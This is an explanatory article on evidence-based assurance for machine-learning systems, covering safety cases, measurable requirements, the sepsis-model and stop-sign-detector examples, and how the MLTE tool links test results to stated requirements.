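# Evidence-based assurance for machine-learning systems: linking measured results to stated requirements before deployment

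## What it means to show that a model meets its requirements

Evidence-based assurance is a way of deciding whether a machine-learning model is fit for a particular use. The people responsible for the model write down what it must do, test it against each requirement, keep the results where others can check them, and use those results to argue whether the model is fit for that use. Much of the method comes from safety engineering, where operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have long had to show in writing that their systems are safe enough to run. Machine learning makes this harder because nobody writes down a trained model's behaviour in advance.

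A typical case is a hospital deciding whether to use a model for early warning of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In the company's own validation at three sites, the model had an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) observe in *RISED* that clinical models usually go into use based on one such number. The number usually comes from held-out data, which the developers set aside from training.

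In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the new version through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, consistent with the company's figure. When the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, 26% of flagged encounters at Oregon Health & Science University involved sepsis, compared with 13% at the University of Michigan.

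Version 2 beat version 1 on every measure at every site, so a hospital already running version 1 has good reason to switch. The decision is harder for a hospital with no such model, because it needs to know how many false alarms its staff can handle for each case caught early, and the AUROC doesn't measure that.

### Why a good average score leaves the question open

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, and a reviewer can compare them with a specification. A trained model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in supervised learning, the usual case. Developers collect pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input, such as a camera image, and each y is its correct label. They assume that some unknown function f produced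 the labels, and they search for a function h that approximates f. They do this by adjusting the model's parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how far h's outputs are from the labels.

The data set therefore takes the place of a detailed specification. Developers of a model that reads road signs don't specify what a stop sign looks like in rain at dusk, and they can't collect every image the camera might capture. Paterson and colleagues also show that some mistakes are more dangerous than others. If the model misses a stop sign, the car can enter a junction at speed. If it reads a sign correctly but places it wrongly, so that an instruction for the exit lane seems to apply to the motorway, the car can brake on the main carriageway. An accuracy score gives these errors the same weight as harmless ones.

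Averages also hide differences between groups of people. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that an overall accuracy figure is a weighted average dominated by its largest groups. Suppose a model is right for 98% of a group that makes up 95% of patients, and for 38% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 95%. Bellibatlu and colleagues found real differences of this kind in a model tested on 99,492 hospital records of people with diabetes. The model easily passed a test of stability under different encodings of the same input, but its AUROC differed by 0.262 between demographic subgroups, and shifting the decision threshold produced a flip rate of up to 49.1% in its decisions. Averages can mislead in the same way for general-purpose language models. *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026)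 gives the example of someone who picks a chemistry tutor by its average over the 57 subjects of the MMLU benchmark and gets a model that is weak at chemistry.

Held-out data usually comes from the same hospitals or cameras that supplied the training data, and according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, tests on such data almost always overstate performance in real use. The first version of Epic's sepsis model had passed internal benchmarks, but on 38,455 hospitalisations at an outside centre it reached an AUROC of only 0.63, missed 67% of sepsis cases and still raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

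Even a test at the right hospital gives a number that belongs to that hospital. The share of alerts that are correct depends on how common the condition is:

correct share = s·p / (s·p + (1 − c)(1 − p))

Here s is the fraction of true cases caught, c is the fraction of healthy patients correctly left alone, and p is how common the condition is. In Oregon, Wong and colleagues measured s = 0.60, c = 0.88 and p = 0.064, which gives about 25%, close to the 26% they observed. Keep s and c the same and lower p to 0.018, the rate at MetroHealth in Cleveland, and the share of correct alerts falls to about 8%. (MetroHealth did better than that, at 20%, because the model left more of its healthy patients alone.)

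### Requirement, claim, evidence, argument, assurance case

The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), which defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. Five terms are central.

A requirement expresses a need, together with its constraints and the conditions under which it applies. To be useful in testing, it also needs a way to tell whether the model meets it. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, and a complete one specifies the property it concerns, the acceptable values, the tolerable uncertainty, and the period and conditions in which it applies. Evidence is the recorded data or documents offered in support of a claim, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. An assurance case is a document that sets all of this out so that an outsider can audit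 it. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that the system is acceptably safe, but an assurance case can also have a different main claim. For example, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies the method to the accuracy of a simulated copy of UK airspace.

Suppose that, before anyone looks at results, the Oregon hospital requires at least one in five encounters flagged by the sepsis model to be a real case, at the threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases. The more specific claim is that version 2, as tuned for this hospital and with its alert score set at 29, will meet that requirement for adult patients over the coming year. The evidence is a measurement over 36,211 encounters, in which 26% of those flagged were real cases (95% confidence interval 25% to 27%).

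Even the low end of the interval lies above 20%. The encounters came from this hospital and this version of the model, and they were consecutive, so nobody picked favourable patients. Applying the result to future patients assumes that the mix of patients and the way staff record data will stay roughly the same. The assurance case sets out this argument in one place and states the assumption explicitly so that a reviewer can challenge it.

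The model fails the same requirement at Michigan, where the measured value is 13%. At MetroHealth the measured value is 20%, with an interval of 19% to 21%, so the test doesn't show whether the model meets the requirement. These sites collected their data after switching the model on, but a hospital could gather the same evidence beforehand by having the model compute scores silently, as the sites did with version 1 after the change.

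The conditions in a claim can matter as much as the number. On Epic's advice, the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available. This exclusion removed 30.1% of sepsis encounters at Michigan. If those encounters are counted as missed, the catch rate falls from 60% to about 42%. The claim that the model "catches 60% of sepsis" would therefore be false at Michigan unless it included the exclusion.

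ISO/IEC/IEEE also distinguish between justifying that the specification meets real needs and justifying that the finished system meets the specification. A model can meet its specification even when the specification does not meet real needs. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a widely used risk score that predicted health-care spending as a stand-in for medical need. Groups with poor access to care spend less, so the score steered Black patients away from extra help. Testing it more thoroughly against spending would not have exposed the problem.

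### Impressions, results and signatures

Many people judge models by trying them out. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found that 82% of 51 survey respondents had "vibe-tested" a model, meaning they had judged its responses to their own prompts. The respondents were volunteers from social media, most of them technical, so the percentage is weak evidence about users in general. Interviews with product teams in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) are more informative because they include people whose job is evaluation. One participant scored outputs systematically but still described the final judgement as based on "vibes".

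Some of those interviewed used informal trials to find out what to measure, which is a sensible way to begin writing requirements. But such trials are poor grounds for approval. If two colleagues come away with different impressions, neither can show that the other is wrong, and six months later nobody can say what the impressions were based on. A result becomes evidence when the criterion was set before the test, someone else could repeat the procedure, and a record links the outcome to the claim.

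"Attest" has two senses in this field. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the test process and Python tool MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation), describes results that "attest to the satisfaction of particular properties". Here the result itself is evidence that the requirement is met, as when a measured response time of 80 milliseconds satisfies a limit of 100. In software security, an attestation is an authenticated statement about a piece of software, as defined in *Software attestations*, part of the SLSA framework for securing software supply chains. *Attestable Audits* (2025) extends this idea to models, with a signed statement that ties digital fingerprints of the model and the test to the result.

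One sense concerns whether a result is authentic, and the other whether the test is relevant to the requirement. A signature can prove that a particular model scored 0.86 on a test that has no bearing on the hospital's need, and an unsigned result from the right test may still be forged. "Cryptographic attestation" is the clearer name for the signed kind.

### Where the method came from

Safety cases developed in Britain, mostly after accidents. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviews six industries and traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, which led to a law requiring nuclear operators to hold a licence and produce a safety case. In 1988, an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. The public inquiry's first recommendation was that operators submit a safety case for each installation (quoted in Thompson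 and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Railways followed in 1994, when privatisation split one network among many companies. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment in 1996.

The theory of safety cases came later than the practice. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of informal argument to make the structured argument an explicit part of the safety case, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) recount in *Safety Cases*.

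In these regimes, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show that its system meets it, by whatever means suit the technology. This arrangement fits machine learning well because the field has no settled rulebook. It is much less certain that safety cases make systems safer. Sujan and colleagues found that industries had adopted them because writing the reasoning down seemed obviously better than leaving it implicit, and that no empirical studies showed an advantage over other kinds of regulation. Civil aviation is an awkward example for supporters of safety cases. Air traffic services use them, but aircraft certification does not require them, and aircraft have an excellent safety record. Five years later, Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases themselves, still called the evidence for the value of safety cases poor.

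Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) applied this tradition to trained models in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, the first survey of methods for producing the necessary evidence. They divided the work into data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Verification uses data that the team prepares independently of the training set, and it may include cases chosen to test a particular requirement. A model that fails goes back to an earlier stage. York researchers later turned a similar sequence into AMLAS, a six-stage method for building a safety case for a learned component. The survey also explains that software engineers use "validation" to mean an independent check that a system serves its users, whereas machine-learning developers use it for the repeated checks they run during training to tune the model.

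### Checklists and model cards

Machine-learning engineers had meanwhile produced their own documents. In 2017, Eric Breck and colleagues published the ML Test Score, a rubric for production readiness in which a team earns points for tests of its data pipelines, its infrastructure and the way it serves the model. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, which are short structured summaries of a model's intended use, evaluation, performance and limitations.

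Model cards and testing rubrics both improve on a bare accuracy figure, but Maffey and colleagues object that neither connects its contents to requirements. A card may truthfully report an AUROC of 0.86, but a hospital still has to work out whether that is good enough, for which patients and at what threshold. A rubric can show that a team tested its pipeline without showing that the model suits a particular ward.

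Model cards also often lack detail where a buyer most needs it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. More than 90% gave evaluation metrics, but although safety evaluation and limitations were often mentioned, few cards covered them in any depth. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found notable gaps in how cards describe evaluation procedures, so a card can report a score without explaining how it was obtained. This omission matters because, according to evidence cited in the same paper, providers' performance claims often differ from the results independent users get.

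### From a need to a decision, and after

Getting from a need to a defensible decision takes seven linked steps: need, requirement, measurement, record, argument, decision and upkeep. A hospital, for example, may need to treat sepsis earlier without exhausting its staff. It turns that need into limits on a model's missed cases and false alarms, tests the model against those limits on its own patients, and records which version, threshold and data produced each result. Someone then uses those records to argue that the model is fit for the hospital's wards, and someone with the authority to refuse decides whether to deploy it.

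People easily forget to keep evidence up to date after deployment, because the decision to deploy feels final. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a framework for robots and similar systems, recommends specifying in advance, as part of the evidence for deployment, which changes or observations call for new restrictions or more testing. The versions of Epic's model in use show why this is needed. By August 2025, 95 health-care organisations were using version 2 and more than 100 still used version 1. Each of the four sites in the 2026 study had tuned version 2 on its own historical patients, so even their results came from slightly different models.

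## Turning a system's needs into requirements that can be measured

A need such as "treat sepsis earlier" or "obey stop signs" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which inputs the model will receive or how many right answers are enough. Someone has to settle both points before testing starts, and each choice can leave out part of the original need.

### Quality attribute scenarios

Software architects have a standard form for writing measurable requirements, called the quality attribute scenario. Len Bass and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute coined the term. arc42's guide *specify quality requirements* lists the six parts of a scenario. The stimulus is an event or condition that reaches the system, and the source is whoever or whatever produced it. The artifact is the part of the system that the stimulus affects, and the environment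 is the conditions at the time. The response is what the system should do, and the response measure is the criterion for telling whether it did so.

MLTE applies the same form to trained models. MLTE's *Negotiation Card*, a form that model developers and system owners fill in together, includes examples from an app that identifies flowers for visitors to a botanical garden. Each part of a scenario corresponds to something in a test case:

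| Part of the scenario | In the garden | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | A picture taken at the garden | Data: labelled pictures of the garden's flowers |
| Source | The flower-identification app | Data source: pictures that come through the app |
| Environment | Normal operations | Context: conditions that the test has to reproduce |
| Artifact | The model | Always the model under test |
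| Response | The model names the flower | Measurement: the share of names that are right |
| Response measure | At least 90% correct, wherever in the garden the visitor is | Passing condition: 90% or more |

The scenario in the table is a fairness requirement that can be read in two ways. MLTE phrases it as correct identification "regardless of garden location" at least 90% of the time. Suppose the garden has ten sections of equal size, and the model is right 92% of the time in nine of them and 72% of the time in the tenth. Its overall accuracy is exactly 90%, so it passes if a tester pools all the pictures but fails if the tester scores each section separately. Since the point is to serve visitors equally well everywhere, the requirement should say "at least 90% in every section".

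Another scenario requires the model to identify blurry pictures at the same rate as sharp ones. Two measured rates will almost never be identical, so the team has to agree on a tolerable difference and on how much blur to test. A third concerns the cheap devices that the garden lends to visitors, which have 512 MB of memory and 128 GB of disk space. The model must run on them without errors caused by a lack of resources. A test on a developer's workstation would not show whether the model meets this requirement. arc42 warns that the full six-part template can be impractical. A team can safely leave out the artifact when it is always the model, but leaving out the environment is riskier.

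The memory limit can also conflict with the accuracy requirement, because the most accurate model may not fit on the device. It's better to discover this while both can still be changed.

### From a hazard to a stop-sign detector

Nothing in the garden example explains why the limit is 90% and not 85%. That hardly matters for a flower guide, but a car needs a limit with a reason behind it. The first two stages of AMLAS are about finding that reason. Stage 1 sets safety requirements for the component without assuming that it uses machine learning, and stage 2 translates them into requirements on the model. (The other four stages cover data, training, verification and deployment.)

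Paterson and colleagues work through the example of a car that must recognise stop signs. The hazard is that the car misses a sign, fails to stop and hits something. They start with the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which might be set by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this number by the number of stop signs a car meets in 1,000 miles gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Each sign appears in many camera frames, so the frame rate and the car's decision rule determine how many of those frames need a correct detection. The car's top speed and worst-case braking determine how far from the sign the car must detect it.

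This reasoning leads to the first safety requirement, which is that the detector must find any stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. The second limits false detections to less than 1% in each frame, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. The third requires the detector to place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because a sign detected in the wrong place may seem to apply to the wrong lane. The paper describes the considerations behind these numbers but doesn't show the arithmetic, so the example is more useful for illustrating the method than for justifying these limits.

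The word "any" in the first requirement means that the test has to score each sign separately. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, a car covers the last 80 metres in just under six seconds and records about 170 frames. Missing 5% of them, scattered through the approach, probably does no harm. But a detector could see 95 signs out of 100 in every frame and never see the other five. It would also succeed in 95% of frames when the results are pooled over all the signs, and the car would drive through five junctions without responding to their signs.

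In stage 2, Paterson and colleagues replace the three safety requirements with one performance requirement on the model: a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting stop signs. A robustness requirement says that the model must keep to this limit as conditions vary:

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | none, 0, 30, 60 |
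| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

Starting from one baseline and varying one condition at a time gives 16 settings. Testing every combination gives 1,728, including a half-hidden, badly damaged sign in heavy fog at night. The requirement doesn't specify which of these the team has to cover, and a model could easily pass on the 16 settings but fail on the full set.

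### How one score can hide a failure

Mean average precision is the usual score for object detectors, and Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, set out how to compute it. A detector draws a box around each object it finds. To decide whether a box D is correct, the tester compares it with the true box G by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover:

IoU = |D ∩ G| / |D ∪ G|

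This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Testers commonly count a detection as correct if the ratio reaches 0.5 or 0.7. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds.

The detector also gives each box a confidence score. If the car accepts boxes with lower scores, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision P against recall R:

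AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

Mean average precision is the mean of this figure over all kinds of object. With only one kind, stop signs, the two figures are the same.

Paterson and colleagues treat the score as a weighted combination of their three safety requirements. To see what the combination can hide, imagine a test with 1,000 frames that each contain one stop sign and 1,000 frames that contain none. Three invented detectors get these results:

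| Detector | Signs found (at least 95% required) | False detections in empty frames (less than 1% required) | Position error (at most 1.2 m required) | Average precision (at least 0.90 required) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 0% | under 1.2 m | 0.92 |
| B | 97% | 2% | under 1.2 m | 0.95 |
| C | 100% | 0% | 1.8 m at 20 m, 7.3 m at 80 m | 1.00 |

All three detectors meet the model requirement, but each breaks a different safety requirement. Detector A raises no false alarms and finds 92% of the signs, so its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.92, and the area under its precision-recall curve is 0.92.

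Detector B finds 970 signs and makes 20 false detections, whose confidence scores are spread evenly among those of the real ones. Its precision therefore stays near 0.98 whatever the confidence cutoff, and 0.97 × 0.98 is about 0.95. Raising the cutoff enough to halve the false detections would also halve the number of signs it finds, so no cutoff satisfies both requirements.

Detector C draws every box 10% too wide and 10% too tall. The intersection over union is 1/1.21, or 0.83, so every box counts as correct at either of the usual thresholds and the detector gets a perfect score. But if the car estimates distance from how large the sign looks, it will estimate about 73 metres for a sign that is 80 metres away.

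Paterson and colleagues recognise that the overlap of two boxes isn't a distance in metres, and they require a written justification for the 0.90 limit. They propose to compute distances from the development images and show that an overlap bad enough to fail the score also violates the 1.2-metre requirement. As worded, this argument would show that a detector with a failing score is unsafe, but the safety case needs to show that a detector with a passing score is safe. Detector C has a passing score but is unsafe, and the proposed calculation would not reveal this.

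Precision can't exceed 1, so the area under the precision-recall curve can't exceed the highest recall the detector reaches. Raising the required area from 0.90 to 0.95 would guarantee that the detector can find at least 95% of signs, but only at its loosest cutoff. It wouldn't guarantee anything about position, or about false alarms at the cutoff the car uses. The direct solution is to keep three separate requirements on the model, in the original units, and measure them all at the cutoff the car will use.

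Under AMLAS, a team that still wants a single score can validate it through expert review or by simulating the whole system with a component that meets the model requirement. The simulation is convincing only if the simulated detector fails in the worst ways the score permits, as A, B and C do.

Average precision is still useful for choosing between detectors. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 detectors into the same simulated self-driving system. Detectors with higher average precision tended to have fewer collisions, with a correlation of 0.90. Computing the score took about four minutes for each detector, and the driving test took three days. The score therefore ranks detectors well, but even the best of the 16 could be too dangerous to use. The experiment also used only one planner (the software that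 chooses the car's path), and another might react differently to the same errors.

Several researchers have tried to make the score reflect how dangerous each error is. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that in one case the detector YOLOv3 had a precision of 0.82 but a safety score of only 0.14. In a rural scene the safety score was higher than the precision, because the object that the detectors struggled to find was far away and irrelevant to safety. Gamerdinger and colleagues weight each object by how soon a collision could happen and how badly it would hurt someone, and they give the worst errors extra weight. These scores are a better guide to danger than average precision. But Gamerdinger and colleagues then merge everything, including lane detection, into one final number, so a team that adopts it as a requirement still has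 to justify how the measures are combined.

### What a sound justification looks like

Requirements engineers have a compact way of writing what a justification has to establish, which Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply to machine learning:

D, S ⊨ R

Here R is what people need, S is what the system is specified to do, and D is what the team assumes about the world. The formula means that whenever D and S hold, R must hold too. In the stop-sign example, S is a score of 0.90, and detectors A, B and C show that R doesn't follow.

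Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives a derivation that a reader can check. The system warns pilots who are taxiing towards a restricted area, and its detector looks for "No Entry" signs. The safety assessment allows the detector to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. (The limit would be stricter if the pilot were not the main safeguard.) The detector processes 12 images in the time available, and the software confirms a sign if at least 6 of them contain a detection. It fails when the detector misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the chance of a miss in any one image, and misses are independent, then:

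P(sign missed) = Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The probability reaches the limit of 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai requires p to be at most 0.1, where the probability is about 0.00005, to leave some margin. The developers can test this requirement as a recall of at least 0.9, and anyone who doubts the number can check how it was derived.

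The weak point is the assumption that the images are independent. Consecutive images from the same camera look alike, so a detector that misses a sign once will probably miss it again. In the extreme case, it misses one sign in ten in all 12 images and never misses the others. It then still meets the limit of 0.1 per image, but misses 500 times as many signs as allowed. Pai acknowledges that the images aren't independent and says that testers must use realistic, correlated images and check every requirement, including the one for a whole taxi operation. The per-image figure is therefore a good target for developers, but it doesn't remove the need to test complete approaches to a sign. The derivation also assumes that nothing in view resembles a "No Entry" sign, and Pai says that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic.

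In their survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) concede that AMLAS, which Hawkins helped develop, doesn't explain in detail how to write such requirements. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a later example from the York group, is more explicit. It starts from a car that must stay in its lane and derives separate limits for a lane detector, including a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. Because the limits are separate, a detector that raises too many false alarms fails even if its recall is good.

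Two steps in their derivation are still weak. First, they calculated that accuracy had to be at least 0.973, but relaxed this to 0.889 because of other safeguards in the car and the results of offline tests. They give no calculation for the difference. Second, the car's estimate of its place in the lane must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row, but the requirement on the model limits only the average squared error, to 0.66. A detector that is wrong by 0.1 metres in 90% of frames and by 2 metres in the rest has an average squared error of about 0.41, so it passes, even though the car can leave its lane if the bad frames come one after another.

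A requirement's assumptions about the world need as much care as its numbers. Bennaceur and colleagues searched a driving simulator for situations in which an automatic braking system failed to stop for pedestrians, and found failures with children, with people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. They describe three possible repairs: improve the system, restate the requirement, or narrow the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For extreme fog they suggest the third. That is reasonable if something stops the car from driving in extreme fog. Otherwise, the failure no longer appears in the test results but can still happen on the road.

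### Which properties to ask about

Most of these examples concern accuracy, and so does most testing. A team that has never had a model run out of memory may not think to write a requirement about memory use. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) lists properties to consider, and MLTE now includes the list.

An international standard for the quality of AI systems already existed, but it mixes properties of the model with properties of the whole system. For example, a model developer working alone can't test whether a product shares a computer peacefully with other software. Lewis and colleagues collected 163 quality attributes from three standards and two earlier studies, wrote each on a card and sorted the cards into groups. After merging duplicates they had 80 groups, and they kept the 44 that a developer could test on the component itself.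 Further rounds of defining and sorting reduced these to 30 attributes in seven categories:

| Category | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Behaviour analysis | analysability, monitorability, testability, understandability |
| Confidence | explainability, functional correctness, interpretability |
| Consistency | repeatability, reproducibility |
| Continued operation | deployability, resilience, reliability, resource utilisation, robustness, time behaviour |
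| Maintenance and evolution | domain adaptability, maintainability, modifiability, portability, replaceability, retrainability, reusability |
| Responsible AI | compliance, economic risk, fairness, health and safety risk, inclusivity, societal and ethical risk |
| Security and privacy | privacy, resistance to malicious use |

To evaluate the list, Lewis and colleagues surveyed 22 invited practitioners. They asked an open question about which properties people test or should test. About 19% of the 128 answers concerned accuracy and similar measures, far more than any other property, and most properties came up only once or twice. All 22 agreed that considering quality attributes helps find problems before a model goes into production.

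The answers to the open question are more useful evidence than the unanimous agreement, because respondents chose their own words. Few people in the field would reject the statement they all agreed with. The survey does not show whether teams that use the list write better requirements or find more faults, though the researchers plan to study people using it within MLTE.

### Who sets the requirements

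The people who run the system know the consequences of its errors, and the developers know what a model can achieve, so the two groups have to negotiate the limit for each property. The MLTE card has separate fields for the risks of false positives and false negatives. In its example of a model that searches recordings for a particular voice, a false positive makes extra work for an analyst, and a false negative may hide information that an investigation needs. An analyst can say how many false positives are tolerable for each recording correctly found, which a developer could only guess. When the team can't measure a goal directly, it must also justify on the card whatever it measures instead. This justification was missing for the single stop-sign score.

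Real projects can be much less orderly. In *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026) studied a model that sorts citizens' proposals by theme for Brazil's national participation platform, which holds more than 60,000 of them. They reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria from 15 months of project records and found that the team had formally recorded only 40% of them. The government side endorsed the work but didn't sponsor it, so the AI team wrote its own requirements. Nobody had specified the themes. When the team asked for a vocabulary, someone suggested an official government taxonomy, which began as a point of comparison and became the standard for judging the model. The taxonomy had institutional authority, but its language was very different from the citizens' own.

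The project had no agreed threshold for accepting the model, and nobody evaluated whether it was useful in practice. The 40% comes from a single project whose lead researcher was a member of the AI team, so it may not be typical. Still, the project shows a difficulty for any method that begins with complete requirements, because people often learn what they want by looking at a model's first results. A team can allow for this by using early experiments to find requirements, then fixing the limits before the test that decides whether to accept the model.

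### Requirements that resist a single threshold

Some limits stay uncertain even when everyone negotiates in good faith, partly because labels can be vague. Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that "pedestrian" has no exact definition, and they cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time on average. If labels are that unstable, a test against a 95% accuracy requirement partly measures how consistent the labellers were.

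Fairness is harder because its different meanings can conflict. Suppose a sepsis model treats two groups of patients equally in the sense that its error rates are the same for both. If sepsis is rarer in one group, a smaller share of that group's alerts will be correct, just as the share fell from about 25% to about 8% when Cleveland's rate of sepsis replaced Oregon's. Making alerts equally likely to be correct in both groups would mean accepting different error rates. The hospital has to decide which kind of equality it wants, because testing can't settle that question. In the survey by Lewis and colleagues, fairness and the other responsible AI attributes received the most mixed ratings of importance.

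Respondents also rated interpretability among the hardest attributes to test. Lewis and colleagues define it as a component's ability to be transparent in its execution and to provide information about how its inputs relate to its outputs. An engineer looking for a fault and a nurse deciding whether to trust an alert need different information, so a requirement has to specify who the explanation is for. A hospital might require that, after seeing an explanation, nine out of ten nurses can say which measurement triggered the alert. This can be tested, but if the explanation is misleading, the nurses could all give the same wrong answer. The hospital would need a separate test of whether changing that measurement changes the alert.

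## Recording test results against each requirement

A team has to record each test result with the requirement it is meant to satisfy. This often goes wrong when one group builds the model and another builds the system around it. *Integrated T&E of ML Capabilities to Improve Mission-Readiness of ML Models* (Lewis, 2024) describes a study of machine-learning projects in the US Defense Department, elsewhere in government and in industry. The study found that missing test cases and test data were one of the largest sources of mistaken assumptions between groups. Model developers had no requirements to test against, and the software engineers who received the models did not know how to test them.

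Two years earlier, Turri, Dzombak and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute had made a similar complaint in *Measuring AI Systems Beyond Accuracy* (2022). They argued that tests often relied on incomplete metrics and took place in isolation from the rest of a system's life cycle. MLTE is meant to fix both problems with one shared set of records. Dotterrer recalls in *Machine Learning Test and Evaluation (MLTE)* that he and his classmates started the project while he was a student at Carnegie Mellon and later a data engineer at the US Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center (AI2C). A team at the Software Engineering Institute still develops it.

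### The 2023 design

In the version that Maffey and colleagues presented in 2023, a team begins with a specification, which lists the properties an acceptable model must have. These might include how well the model does its task and how much it costs to train. Since there are usually several ways to assess a property, the team chooses a measurement, which is a function that produces a result. A validator then compares the result with the range of acceptable values. The team saves the specification and the results in an artifact store, and the software combines them into a report that lists the results under the properties they support.

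The paper's example specification has two properties, task efficacy and training cost. The sample code computes the model's accuracy, records how heavily training used the processor, and saves both results. Finally, it links the accuracy to task efficacy and checks that the accuracy is greater than 0.85.

The limit of 0.85 first appears in that last step, after the team has saved the result. A developer who saw an accuracy of 0.86 could pick 0.85 as the limit, and the report would look the same as if everyone had agreed on 0.85 beforehand. The code also never checks training cost against a requirement, because it doesn't set an acceptable amount of processor use or attach the measurement to the property. These are short listings meant to introduce a prototype, so they aren't evidence of how real teams used it. But anyone reading a test report should check when the team set each limit and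 whether every requirement has a result.

### One requirement from start to finish

In the current design, teams set the threshold earlier. According to MLTE's user guide, a team now writes a test suite instead of a specification. Each test case in the suite has a goal, a threshold and a link to a quality attribute scenario on the negotiation card. The team can add the measurement when it writes the test case or later. MLTE now uses "evidence" for what the 2023 version called a "result".

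The botanical garden app shows how this works. Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation*, remove the ambiguity in its fairness requirement by grouping the test pictures by garden section and applying the 90% limit to each group. When the team saves this scenario on the negotiation card, the software gives it an identifier, such as "qas1". In simplified form, the rest of the process looks like this:

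```
# Before the test: a test case that points to scenario qas1
case = TestCase(
    identifier  = "accuracy by section",
    goal        = "Check that the app works well everywhere in the garden",
    scenarios   = ["qas1"],
    measurement = share_of_correct_names_in_each_section,
    validator   = lowest_share >= 0.90
)

# The test: run the model and keep the numbers
evidence = case.measurement(model, labelled_pictures)
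store.save(evidence)

# After the test: compare the numbers with the limit
result = case.validator(evidence)
report = combine(negotiation_card, result)
```

For the model that does badly in one of the garden's ten sections, the measurement produces ten numbers, the lowest of which is 0.72, so the test case fails. A reader of the report can look up the failed test case, follow "qas1" to the negotiation card and find out why the team wanted the limit.

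According to its source code, MLTE's *validator* class stores the threshold used in the comparison, the success and failure messages, and the condition itself as readable code. Storing the condition is useful because people write the messages and can make mistakes. If the success message is "works in every section" but the condition only tests overall accuracy, an auditor can find the error by reading the condition.

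Some requirements need human judgement. The garden, for example, might want a botanist to approve the descriptions shown with each flower. A team can give such a test case a validator that has no condition and only records a note. The outcome is then "Info" instead of success or failure, and MLTE's *test suite validator* accepts the case even if it has no evidence attached. MLTE's *Creating a new Demo* describes a separate step in which a person judges the cases that software can't. Until someone has done that, an Info entry leaves the question open, and readers shouldn't count it as a pass.

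MLTE makes it easy to link a result to a requirement but doesn't make the link compulsory. A test case needs only a name and a goal, so a team can save one that has no scenario, measurement or validator. This is convenient during drafting, but a finished report may have gaps. A reviewer should check that every test case points to a requirement and that every requirement has a test case, because an untested requirement doesn't produce a failure.

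By default, MLTE's server keeps everything in temporary memory, so a team that wants to keep its records has to choose a folder or a database to store them. The team also types in the model's name and version, and MLTE accepts any text for these. If someone retrains the model without changing either, the old results will appear to belong to the new model. Preventing this requires a digital fingerprint of the model file.

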